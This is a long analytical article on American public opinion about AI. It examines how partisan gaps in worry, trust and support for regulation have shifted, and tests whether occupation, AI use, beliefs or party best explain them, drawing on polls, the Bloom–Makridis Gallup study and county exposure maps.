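Much of this reversal probably comes from the change of president. Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Trump in 2026, so a question about "the U.S. government" partly measures opinion of the president. When Pew asked 3,605 adults a similar question in March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans already trusted the United States at least somewhat to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats.

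The pattern flipped when the same survey asked about the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans trusted to regulate AI well. Democrats were more likely to trust the EU than their own country. Most people in both parties distrusted China, including 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats. Partisans evidently judge the regulator as well as the idea of regulation. A voter who doubts that the government can regulate AI well may still want it to do more.

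Trust in companies is harder to explain that way, since the election did not change who runs AI companies. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026 the Republican figure had fallen to 53% and the Democratic figure had risen to 65%. The overall figure was 59% in both years.

The party gap in reputation scores also widened for OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. These gaps are differences between scores, so they are not comparable with the percentage-point gaps in the table. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, said that big technology companies had leaned left in its ratings for a decade and that most AI firms had now shifted right.

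Anthropic was an exception, with a party gap of 1 point. It ranked 15th of the 100 companies overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. The poll came after Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios did not test whether that dispute kept the gap small, and many respondents may have known little about it. In Navigator's October survey, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 65% were unfamiliar with OpenAI's, Sam Altman.

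Fear that AI could end humanity has changed in much the same way, though the available comparison is by ideology rather than party. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. In September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were.

| Measure | Earlier gap | Latest gap |
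|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | R +13 (2023) | D +1 (2025) |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | R +16 (2024) | D +13 (2026) |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | R +1 (2024) | D +12 (2026) |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, by ideology | Conservatives +3 (2023) | Liberals +17 (2026) |

In every row, Democrats or liberals have become more worried than Republicans or conservatives. Nearly all the change in fear of extinction came from liberals, as conservatives' fear barely changed. On the other measures, Democrats became more worried and Republicans less.

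### How the question changes the answer

Questions that name Trump produce the widest gaps. In the *Trump and AI* poll, the parties were 36 points apart on Trump's handling of AI policy but 7 points apart on whether safety should come before innovation. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance overall, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were not sure. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved of his handling of AI and 10% were unsure.

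Polls also disagree about which party would handle AI better. A September New York Times/Siena poll found Republicans narrowly ahead, as Rothschild reported, and AI was the only issue in the poll on which they led. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats 13 points ahead. In April, Fox News (2026) had found Democrats 5 points ahead.

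| Poll | Date in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | April 17–20 | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, reported by Rothschild | Published September 15 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | September 24–28 | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 29 | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Navigator Research | October 1–5 | 32% | 23% | 44% |

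The last column varies far more than the Democratic lead, because pollsters differ in how they handle people without a preference. Almost everyone in the Fox News poll named a party. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% of adults said they trusted neither party to do a good job. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, and 13% did. When a poll doesn't offer "neither" as an answer, people with no opinion on AI policy guess or choose their own party. In the Fox News poll, 84% of Republicans chose their own party.

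The respondents also differ. Fox News and Quinnipiac interviewed registered voters, while AP-NORC sampled all adults, including people with little interest in either party. But Pew also found a large share choosing neither party: 51% of adults in its July survey agreed with neither on policies to deal with AI.

The gap also depends on how pollsters treat independents, most of whom lean towards a party, as Daniller and colleagues note. Pew counts these leaners as partisans, while YouGov reports independents separately. In YouGov's September poll, 45% of independents called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans. If, for illustration, each party gained leaners equal to half its own number and 45% of them saw very serious risks, the Democratic figure would fall to about 50%, the Republican figure would rise to about 34%, and the gap would shrink from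 24 points to 16. Leaners probably resemble the party they lean towards, so the gap on Pew's definition would be somewhere between 16 and 24 points.

AP-NORC found a wider gap on the pace of AI than YouGov did, and differences in how the two pollsters count leaners (independents who lean toward a party) cannot explain it. AP-NORC probably counts leaners with the parties, which would tend to narrow its gaps. In its July poll, the margin of error was 8.2 points for independents and 5.4 for Democrats, which implies that the poll had fewer than half as many independents as Democrats.

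## Do the parties differ on AI because their supporters do different jobs?

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to have a degree, and their jobs are somewhat more exposed to AI, so part of the party gap on AI could come from the work people do. *The Politics of AI*, by Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis, who works at Gallup and Arizona State University, is probably the most detailed test of this idea. Its first version, from February 2026, analyses 34,749 responses from 17,369 workers aged 25 to 65 in the Gallup Workforce Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. Gallup asked them about AI once in 2024 and three times in 2025.

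### Use of AI at work

Gallup asked workers how often they used AI in their role, defining AI broadly as a computer doing or improving a task that people normally do. Bloom and Makridis counted anyone who answered "daily" or "a few times a week" as a frequent user. In the second quarter of 2024, 13.2% of Democrats and 9.6% of Republicans were frequent users. By the last quarter of 2025, the figures were 27.8% and 22.5%. Use grew so fast that Republicans were only about half a year behind Democrats, whose figure for the second quarter of 2025 was 21.4%.

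Democrats and Republicans who used AI also used it for somewhat different things, roughly as one would expect if the two groups did different work. Democrats were more likely to use it to generate ideas (49.7% against 41.7%) and to pull information together. Republicans were more likely to use it with customers (22.1% against 14.5%) and to make predictions.

Bloom and Makridis tested this with a series of regressions on all four rounds together. Each one estimates how much more likely Democrats were than Republicans to be frequent users, holding a different set of factors constant.

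| Held constant, besides the date of the survey | Democrats' lead in frequent use |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 points |
| Age, sex, race, marriage and children | 4.1 points |
| Education | 0.8 points |
| Broad occupation | 1.6 points |
| Industry | 2.3 points |
| All of these | −2.1 points |

Controlling for education alone reduces the gap in frequent AI use between Democrats and Republicans from 4.8 points to 0.8, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the panel, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a degree, and graduates were 16.2 points more likely to be frequent users than workers with no college education. Multiplying the 27-point difference in degrees by 16.2 points gives 4.4 points. Republicans were more likely to have attended college without getting a bachelor's degree, which offsets 0.4 points of that. The remaining 4.0 points account for the whole drop in the gap.

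Occupation and industry also account for much of the gap when Bloom and Makridis adjust for them separately. The reductions overlap because a degree in accounting, for example, leads to a job in accounting, so nobody can say how much of the 4.8 points is due to education and how much to occupation. In this sample, adjusting for education reduces the gap slightly more than adjusting for occupation or industry.

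With all the controls included, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than Republicans to use AI frequently. This reversal deserves less weight than the disappearance of the Democratic lead. The regression could use only 27,011 of the responses because many workers' records lacked an occupation or industry. When Bloom and Makridis scored use on a scale from 0 to 10, the Democratic lead fell from 0.67 to −0.10, which was not statistically significant.

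### The gap in exposure is small

Bloom and Makridis also gave each worker the 2023 exposure score for their occupation, using its standard weighting. In late 2025, Democrats averaged 0.459 and Republicans 0.433. Over the whole period, the gap was 0.176 standard deviations. Adjusting for education, industry and personal characteristics reduced it to 0.030, and also adjusting for how long people had worked for their employer reduced it to 0.007. Democrats and Republicans with the same education in the same industry therefore tend to hold similarly exposed jobs.

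Even the unadjusted gap in exposure between the parties, 0.176 standard deviations, is too small to explain much of the partisan difference in opinion. In the Annenberg survey of early 2026, Democrats were 18 points more likely than Republicans to worry about losing their job or hours to AI. For exposure alone to produce that difference, each standard deviation would have to raise the share of workers who worry by 102 points (18 / 0.176), which is impossible.

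Even if random errors cut the scores' correlation with true exposure to 0.5, the parties' supporters would differ in true exposure by only about 0.35 standard deviations. Each standard deviation would still have to raise worry by about 51 points to explain the party gap in worry.

The parties differ far more in education than in exposure, so education could contribute more to their disagreement on AI. King's College London found that British graduates were 11 points more likely than non-graduates to worry about AI replacing their job. If the same were true in the United States, the 27-point difference between the parties in the share of supporters with degrees would produce a gap of about 3 points in worry.

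### A gap in job fear that composition does not explain

Gallup also asked workers how likely it was that technology or AI would eliminate their job within five years. In the first version of the study, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it somewhat or very likely. If the parties did not differ, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 36% of the time. Democrats' jobs were more exposed to AI and they used it more, but they were hardly more likely to expect to lose their jobs.

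By May 2026, Bloom and Makridis had revised *The Politics of AI* to include data from the first quarter of the year. The gap between the parties in job fear had grown to 4.2 points. They describe it as the one difference that "resists this compositional explanation", and suggest that the parties' beliefs may be starting to diverge faster than their circumstances.

The main reason to doubt that jobs explain the parties' difference on AI is timing. The kinds of work that Democrats and Republicans do cannot have changed much in a few months. The gap in exposure to AI was no wider at the end of 2025 than in the middle of the year, and Democrats already had many more graduates when the parties' fears were about equal.

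Because more Democrats are graduates, the party gap could still have widened if graduates in both parties had become more afraid of losing their jobs to technology. The share of all employees who expected technology to eliminate their job rose from 15% in 2025 to 18% in early 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Graduates make up a little under half of the workers in the study. If they accounted for the entire rise, the share of graduates with this fear rose by about 6.5 points. The 27-point difference between the parties in the share of graduates would then have added 1.8 points to the party gap (6.5 × 0.27), a little over half of the actual increase of 3.2 points. Attributing the entire rise to graduates makes the estimated effect of education as large as it reasonably can be.

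Employers' adoption of AI adds even less to the party gap. Democrats were about 9 points more likely to work for an organisation that had introduced AI tools. According to Gallup, 23% of workers at such organisations expected to lose their job to AI or automation within five years, compared with 18% of all employees. If four in ten employees work at such organisations, they are about 8 points more likely than other employees to expect this, which would add less than 1 point to the gap.

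The change of president does not fit the timing of the new gap well either. Donald Trump took office in January 2025, but Democrats were no more fearful than Republicans in the data through the end of that year. However, the gap comes from a single quarter, so it is less certain than an estimate from several rounds.

Other polls from 2026 asked different questions and found wider gaps. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll conducted June 3 to 8, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking a job in their household (The Star, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). Ipsos (2026) gives margins of error of 2.7 points for Democrats and 2.6 for Republicans, so the margin on the 14-point gap is just under 4 points.

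According to the article, the Democratic Party attracts more graduates. If the parties differ in education among all adults about as much as they do in Gallup's panel, where the gap in graduate share is 27 points, graduates would have to be about 50 points more worried than other people for education alone to produce a 14-point gap (14 / 0.27 = 52).

The Annenberg and Gallup results are harder to reconcile. Both concern workers in early 2026, but the party gap was 18 points in Annenberg's survey and 4.2 in Gallup's. Gallup asked workers to forecast what would happen to their own jobs over five years, whereas Annenberg asked whether people were worried, and its question also covered a cut in hours. People can worry about something they think is unlikely, so Democrats and Republicans may differ more in how they feel about AI and work than in what they expect to happen to their own jobs.

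### What the Gallup study cannot settle

Bloom and Makridis measured what people do with AI and what they expect for their jobs. They had no data on whether the same workers wanted stricter rules, trusted AI companies or thought AI was developing too fast. The makeup of each party's supporters explains the party gap in AI use, but it could explain much less of the gap on regulation, which was 24 points in the Annenberg survey.

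The sample also leaves out many independents. Gallup asked workers whether they considered themselves Republicans, Democrats or independents. Bloom and Makridis assigned independents to the party they had most recently named in an earlier round and dropped those who had never named one, which removed 19,333 of 60,062 responses, almost a third. Dropping people with no party probably widens the gaps between the parties, while counting former Democrats and Republicans as current ones probably narrows them.

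Independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans in their use of AI. When the researchers counted them separately, 26.3% were frequent users at the end of 2025, compared with 27.6% of Democrats and 22.2% of Republicans.

Democrats also outnumbered Republicans in the final sample by 59% to 41%, even after weighting, whereas Ipsos's June poll of all adults included slightly more Republicans than Democrats. Comparing the parties doesn't require equal numbers, but the comparison would be misleading if the Republicans who remain in a workforce panel were unusual.

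Finally, the occupational categories are coarse. In the regressions on AI use, Bloom and Makridis sorted workers into the roughly two dozen major groups of the federal classification. The legal group, for example, includes both lawyers and paralegals. If Democrats and Republicans hold different jobs within such a group, the adjustment doesn't account for the difference. Gallup had the most detailed occupational code for only a third of the sample.

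Finer occupation codes would also leave a lot unexplained. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and found that in most occupations where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers do. Workers with nearly identical jobs therefore often differ in whether they use it. Politics could be one reason, but the Gallup results suggest it is not a major one.

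### What county maps add

Another way to compare exposure with party is by county. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, a Brookings report from June, found that 62 of the 100 US counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election. Those 62 held 75% of the 100 counties' combined population. They include Manhattan, San Francisco and the counties around Seattle and Silicon Valley.

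The researchers scored jobs using Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, giving tasks that users hand over to the chatbot twice the weight of tasks they work through with it. They then averaged the scores across each county's mix of jobs. Because computing jobs are heavily overrepresented among Claude users, this method may exaggerate the exposure of counties with large technology industries.

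The researchers also found that more exposed states tended to vote Democratic. Exposure was 13% to 17% in Massachusetts, New York, California and Washington, D.C., and 10% or 11% in Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota. In 2024 Trump carried Nevada, the least exposed state, but he also carried Arizona and Georgia, which were among the 15 most exposed.

Muro and colleagues suggest that strongly Democratic counties may come to have some of the most agitated voters of the AI era, but they caution that the correlation is not causal. The Gallup results are another reason for doubt, since Democrats in 2024 and 2025 had jobs that were more exposed to AI but were not noticeably more afraid of losing them.

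*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compares counties, using millions of online job adverts to measure how much employers' demand for AI skills grew in each occupation between the 2020 and 2024 elections. For each county, it combines that growth with each occupation's share of local employment around 2009, long before the AI boom. This is meant to separate the effect of AI hiring from other changes in the county at the time.

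Across 2,715 counties, a rise of one standard deviation in this measure increased the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.4 points relative to other counties. The researchers put that rise at about 0.1% in the share of vacancies asking for AI skills. Democrats lost ground nationally between the two elections, so in many places the effect would have meant a smaller loss.

Antoniades and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that AI hiring improved the local economy and voters rewarded the Democrats as the party in the White House. In line with this, the effect was about 5 points in Republican strongholds and about 2 in Democratic ones. In a large national survey, moderates and independents in places with more AI hiring were also less likely to be unemployed, thought better of the economy and approved more of Joe Biden. The other explanation is that AI jobs attracted graduates,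 who tend to vote Democratic. The share of graduates did rise in places where Democrats were already strong.

The study's main result held after adjusting for trade, industrial robots and the pandemic. As the researchers expected, the same method found no visible effect in the 2016 and 2020 elections, before most firms had adopted AI. Still, 3.4 points is a very large effect for a change of about one advert in a thousand. The estimate may partly reflect broader growth in professional jobs that the adjustments did not capture.

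Whatever its cause, the effect is not a reaction to AI as a threat. The study measured employers' demand for AI skills, which is good for a local economy, whereas the Brookings measure tracks work that AI can take over. The study also did not measure voters' opinions of AI. If voters were rewarding the president's party for a strong local economy, the same boom could have helped Republicans once Trump was in office, while the arrival of graduates would still help Democrats.

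Neither study can show what exposed workers think, because a pattern among counties may not hold among the people who live in them. Assuming that it does is known as the ecological fallacy. In the invented example below, each county has 1,000 workers, all of whom vote.

| Invented figures | County X | County Y |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in exposed jobs | 400 | 200 |
| Workers who vote Democratic | 600 | 400 |
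| Exposed workers who vote Democratic | 200 of 400 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Other workers who vote Democratic | 400 of 600 (67%) | 340 of 800 (43%) |

In both county X and county Y, workers exposed to AI are less likely to vote Democratic than their neighbours. But county X is more exposed than county Y and votes more Democratic, so a map would wrongly suggest that exposed workers are Democrats. County X could be Democratic because it is a city, and cities attract both office jobs and Democratic voters who do other work.

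The Brookings map may still matter to members of Congress, who represent places, but a survey that asks the same person about party and work is a better guide to opinion. In the Gallup panel, workers with exposed jobs leaned Democratic, as the map suggests. But the parties' average exposure scores differed by less than 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale in every round of the survey in 2024 and 2025.

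## Which predicts worry about AI better: occupation, party, or something else?

*The American Worker Project 2025 Topline* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, is the most direct attempt to find out whether work, party or general outlook best predicts worry about AI. From August 13 to 20, 2025, the polling firm Echelon Insights interviewed 1,512 Americans who had a job or were looking for one. Of these, 42% called AI a threat to the availability or quality of jobs for American workers, while 28% called it an opportunity. Asked about their own careers, 24% saw a threat and 31% an opportunity.

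The Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* compared how often different groups chose "threat". In the table, "none" means no statistically significant difference.

| Group, compared with other workers | AI threatens jobs in general | AI threatens own career |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use AI | +31 points | +18 points |
| Think good jobs are hard to find, think America no longer values hard work, or dislike their career | +18 to +26 | +9 to +15 |
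| Earn less than $50,000 | +13 to +19 | +8 to +9 |
| Service workers | +13 to +19 | None |
| Live in a rural area | +13 to +19 | None |
| Women | About +10 | None |
| Democrats | None | +8 to +9 |
| Aged 50 or over | None | None |

Democrats worried more than other workers about their own careers, but there was no detectable difference by party in worry about jobs in general. Service workers worried more than other workers about jobs in general, but not more about their own careers.

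Service workers and low earners mostly hold jobs with low exposure scores, so these results are evidence against the idea that exposed workers worry most. The wording of the question may explain some of this, because respondents had to choose between threat, opportunity and no net effect. An analyst in a highly exposed job may expect both gains and losses from AI and choose "opportunity", while a shop worker who expects no gains considers only the threat.

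The pattern reverses when the question is only about job loss. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers to estimate the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. Workers in the more exposed occupations, ranked by the 2023 scores, gave an average of 21%, compared with 16% for those in less exposed occupations.

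### How a Shapley decomposition divides the credit

The Economic Innovation Group's researchers sorted predictors into pessimistic beliefs, AI use and personal characteristics to see which kind mattered most. These groups overlap, so the order in which a researcher adds predictors to a regression affects how important each one looks. Low earners, for example, are less likely to use AI, so income adds less to a regression that already includes AI use.

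A Shapley decomposition enters the predictors in every possible order and averages how much each one adds to the share of variation explained. In an invented example, beliefs alone explain 12% of the variation in worry, AI use alone 10% and characteristics alone 6%. Beliefs and use together explain 18%, beliefs and characteristics 16%, use and characteristics 14%, and all three 20%.

| Order of adding (invented figures) | Beliefs add | AI use adds | Characteristics add |
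|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, use, characteristics | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Beliefs, characteristics, use | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Use, beliefs, characteristics | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Use, characteristics, beliefs | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Characteristics, beliefs, use | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Characteristics, use, beliefs | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The averages add up to the 20% that all three explain together. Beliefs therefore account for 45% of that total (9 / 20), AI use for 35% and characteristics for 20%.

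In the real survey, pessimistic beliefs accounted for about 47% of the explained variation in worry about jobs in general, AI use for 37% to 38%, and characteristics for 16% to 17%. The shares were almost the same for worry about one's own career, with beliefs at 45%.

### How much did the predictors explain altogether?

These shares divide only the variation that the regression explains. In the invented example, they would still be 45%, 35% and 20% if the three bundles together explained 2% of the variation in worry instead of 20%. The think tank's article does not give the total variation explained, but its other figures allow a rough estimate.

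About a third of the workers did not use AI, and they were 31 points more likely to see a threat to jobs in general. If that is a simple difference between the two groups, AI use alone explains about 9% of the variation (0.33 × 0.67 × 0.31² = 0.021, out of a total variance of 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.244). A predictor's Shapley contribution is normally no larger than what it explains alone. Since AI use accounts for 37% to 38% of the explained variation, all the predictors together would then explain no more than about 24% of the total variation.

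The same calculation for worry about one's own career gives a total of about 10%. Characteristics, which include party and type of work, would then explain less than 4% of the variation in worry about jobs in general and less than 2% in worry about one's own career. Groups can still differ considerably, as the 31-point gap between users and non-users shows, but most of the variation in worry among workers comes from things this model does not capture.

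Some of the variation in worry about AI can't be predicted from any stable trait. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which mostly the same people answered the same questions in early 2026 and again that summer. Their answers about AI's likely impact on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two rounds. If that correlation measures how stable the answers are, even a perfect measure of someone's job or party could explain at most about 64% of the variation in them.

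### What the bundles hide

The survey is a weak test of the occupational claim. Respondents described their work as white-collar, blue-collar or service, categories far cruder than an exposure score. The researchers compared service workers with everyone else, so the comparison group mixed office workers, whose jobs tend to be highly exposed, with factory workers, whose jobs mostly are not. This comparison could have hidden a large difference between programmers and roofers.

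The test of party is also coarse because the researchers compared people who called themselves Democrats with everyone else, including independents who lean Democratic. Of the respondents, 31% were Democrats and 37% were Republicans. If independents fell halfway between the parties, a 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans would appear as a gap of about 9 points between Democrats and everyone else.

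The survey's margin of error was 3.5 points, so a gap of up to about 7 points between Democrats and other workers could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. Party may therefore have made a modest difference to worry about jobs in general, even though the survey found none.

The article groups party and type of work with income, sex, age, education and living in a rural area, and gives no separate share for party. These seven traits account for an average of a little over 2% of the explained variation each. AI use alone accounts for about three times as much as the average belief. Beliefs account for the largest share as a group because there are four of them, including an unfavourable view of capitalism.

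The researchers conclude that existing beliefs predict views of AI much better than "who we are" does. The larger problem is that worry about AI may cause some of those beliefs. Someone who fears that AI will destroy jobs, for example, has a reason to say that good jobs are hard to find.

Party can also shape beliefs. Democrats are more pessimistic than Republicans about the economy while Donald Trump is president, and people's beliefs about who will gain or lose from AI also differ by party, according to PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. If so, a Shapley decomposition would attribute some of party's influence to beliefs.

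Some of occupation's influence is probably attributed to AI use in the same way. Hartley and colleagues found that exposure scores strongly predict which occupational groups use AI at work. In the Economic Innovation Group's survey, 72% of workers earning more than $50,000 used AI for work or personal tasks, compared with 49% of rural workers. If a person's job leads them to use AI, and using it changes how they feel about it, the job indirectly caused that change. In the invented example, characteristics explain 6% when they are added first and 4% on average, so researchers who thought they came first would put their share at 30% instead of 20%.

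Finally, the survey is from August 2025. Pew had found the parties about equally concerned about AI that June, and the party gap in expected job loss appeared in Gallup's data only in early 2026. Even if Democrats were no more worried than other workers about jobs in general at the time of the survey, that may have changed.

### Does using AI make people less worried?

Researchers at the Economic Innovation Group suggest that using AI works as a kind of exposure therapy, because users see its limits and how it can help them. Another possible explanation is that people already at ease with AI choose to use it.

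An experiment in Britain separated the two explanations by randomly assigning some of 1,041 working-age adults to use generative AI (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia 2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*). Those who used it became more positive about the technology and did not come to see it as riskier. Use can therefore improve attitudes, at least briefly, but one session in an experiment is a poor guide to the effect of using AI at work every day.

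Among workers who already use AI, those who use it more tend to worry more about losing their job to it. Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. Those using AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it at 25%, compared with 18% for other workers. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher.

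The median user spent five hours a week with AI, which by that estimate would add only 1.6 points. Something else must explain most of the 7-point difference between users and non-users, and the kind of work they do is an obvious candidate.

Fear of AI also varies with what people use it for. Nearly half of the less fearful users relied on it for writing, compared with about a third of the more fearful. The more fearful were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and technology design. This fits Hartley and colleagues' suggestion that workers learn from using AI what it can replace. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on job postings or layoffs in exposed occupations.

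Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston links workers' worry about AI to how much they benefit from it. *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* draws on a panel of about 1,300 heads of household. People who handed some of their tasks to AI but saw little gain in productivity were the most concerned about their jobs, while those who saw the largest gains were relatively optimistic.

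This helps to reconcile the surveys. Someone who uses AI to draft emails may see an opportunity, and someone who watches it write the code they are paid to write may see a threat, although both count as users. The surveys also define use differently. The Economic Innovation Group counted personal use as well as use at work, and half of its respondents used AI for personal tasks. A worker who asks ChatGPT to plan a holiday learns little about whether it can do their job.

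### Party against AI use in 2026

The table uses the Annenberg survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 to compare two gaps across several questions. One is between Democrats and Republicans, and the other is between people who had not used AI in the past month and heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day. A minus sign means that heavy users gave the answer more often.

| Answer, June–July 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Non-users | Heavy users | Use gap |
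|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 | 54% | 29% | 25 |
| Impact on education and skills will be negative | 46% | 33% | 13 | 49% | 31% | 18 |
| Impact on jobs will be negative | 66% | 50% | 16 | 58% | 57% | 1 |
| Impact on jobs will be very negative | 37% | 26% | 11 | 41% | 26% | 15 |
| Impact on privacy will be negative | 74% | 65% | 9 | 68% | 69% | −1 |
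| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | 71% | 63% | 8 |

AI use was a much better predictor than party of whether people expected AI to be bad for the country, but party was the better predictor of whether they wanted more regulation. The 5-point party gap on the first question and the 8-point gap by AI use on the second could both be noise, because the margins of error are roughly 7 or 8 points for the party gap and 10 for the use gap.

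Non-users and heavy users of AI were almost equally likely to expect it to have a negative effect on jobs, but non-users were 15 points more likely to expect a very negative one. Non-users were also more often unsure (14% against 5%), which lowers the share of them who expected a negative effect.

Age mattered more than party in views on jobs. Among adults under 30, 69% expected a negative effect, compared with 50% of those aged 65 or over. On regulation, the two age groups differed by only 4 points (74% and 70%).

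Party was clearly a stronger predictor than AI use of whether people worried about their own jobs. When the center asked in February and March, employed Democrats were 18 points more likely than employed Republicans to worry about losing their job or hours to AI. Among employed people, about 46% of non-users, 39% of light users and 42% of heavy users were worried. In 2025, the Economic Innovation Group had found that AI use was the strongest predictor of worry about one's own career, but its question also let workers call AI an opportunity.

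These are raw differences between groups. The center did not adjust the party gaps for use, age or education, and it did not report occupation.

### Trust and values

Some researchers explain worry about AI by people's trust and values. *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”* (Li, Zheng and Xu, 2025) compared how well trust, media use, knowledge and ways of coping with the perceived threat of AI predicted opinions of AI in a survey of 981 American adults. Trust was the strongest predictor and knowledge the weakest. People who trusted AI companies and science more had a better opinion of AI, while people with greater scientific literacy had a worse one.

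The study did not include occupation or party among its four explanations, so it can't show that trust is a better predictor than either. Trust in AI companies is also close to an opinion of AI. Someone who dislikes AI will probably distrust the companies that make it, so a strong association between the two is little evidence of where either came from.

*In AI We Trust* (2025) reports a nationally representative American survey in which people with more trust in those responsible for managing AI supported the technology more. This link differed significantly in strength or direction between liberals and conservatives.

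Research on how cultural values relate to views of AI goes back further. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT's release. They measured individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and scepticism about technology, along with age, sex, race, education, income, type of job, urban or rural residence and political orientation from liberal to conservative.

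| Outcome, 2021 | Variation explained without values | With values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 13% | 27% |
| AI will benefit society | 11% | 26% |
| Support for using AI | 46% | 47% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 9% | 24% |
| Government should regulate AI | 8% | 20% |

Adding the four values more than doubled the share of variation explained for every outcome except support for using AI. The models for use, management and regulation also included whether people thought AI would benefit them or society. People who expect a benefit tend to support using AI, which explains why the share for that outcome is so high even without the values.

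Adding values improves the prediction partly because of how the researchers measured them. They identified sceptics by asking people, for example, whether they were "worried about where all this technology is leading" and felt uncomfortable about new technologies. Someone who worries about technology will usually worry about AI, so this predictor overlaps with the outcome much more than a job title does.

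The 2021 study did include type of work and politics in the same model. People in analytical jobs saw more personal benefit from AI and were more willing to see it used, but were also more likely to want it managed and regulated. Conservatives were more hesitant than liberals about using AI, but less supportive of government regulation. The benefit people expected from AI affected their support for using it far more than their views on regulation.

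O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 people who had just taken a graduate course in AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology, nearly all of whom worked or had worked in computing or another technical field. On a five-point scale, these technology workers rated AI's benefit to themselves 1.04 points higher than the public did and its benefit to society 0.82 points higher. They supported careful management of AI slightly more than the public, by 0.28 points, but the two groups' views on government regulation were almost identical.

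These respondents were programmers and engineers in some of the occupations most exposed to AI, so their answers fit the idea that exposure can bring optimism as well as fear. They were also younger, richer and more liberal than the public, 81% were men, and they had chosen to study AI. The sample was too small for the researchers to separate the effects of their jobs and their values. Programmers answering in 2021 had also not yet seen AI write much of their code.

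People's motives for working may also predict worry about AI. Jacobs found that 26% of workers worked mainly for pay, about a third for purpose or learning, 23% for company and community, and 17% for status. These motives were spread evenly across income levels and between white-collar and blue-collar workers, so occupation can't explain them.

Workers motivated mainly by pay had the most negative view of AI's likely political effects. But among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, pessimism rose most among those who valued work for other reasons. These findings are about AI's political effects in four countries, not worry about AI in general, but they suggest that people with the same job and expectations can react differently because they want different things from work.

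### Support for regulation

Predicting worry about AI is a different task from predicting which AI laws people want. No study published in 2026 appears to include both an occupational exposure score and party identification in one model of support for AI laws. *The Politics of AI* measures both for the same workers, but it examines their use of AI and their fear of losing a job. Lall's *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* links exposure to Western Europeans' views on redistribution rather than on AI laws.

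The closest study is about support for regulation and uses broader measures than occupation and party. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, in December 2025. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that AI requires regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg tested broad occupational class, left–right ideology, demographic traits, trust, knowledge of AI and perceived risk together as predictors of that agreement.

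Neither occupational class nor ideology made a statistically significant difference to support for regulation. Manual workers and professionals scored within 0.1 points of people outside the labour force, other things being equal, and people on the left and right were about as close to those in the centre. People who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as a low risk. Older, richer and more educated people also supported regulation more. The whole model, which allowed for differences between countries, explained 15% of the variation.

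Perceived risk is itself an opinion about AI, so the result doesn't explain why some people see more risk than others. Trust may be part of the explanation. People who trusted technology companies more tended to see AI as less risky (a correlation of −0.37), but that trust had almost no correlation with support for regulation (0.04). The strongest predictor of Americans' general opinion of AI in Li and colleagues' survey could therefore be a poor predictor of whether they want laws on AI.

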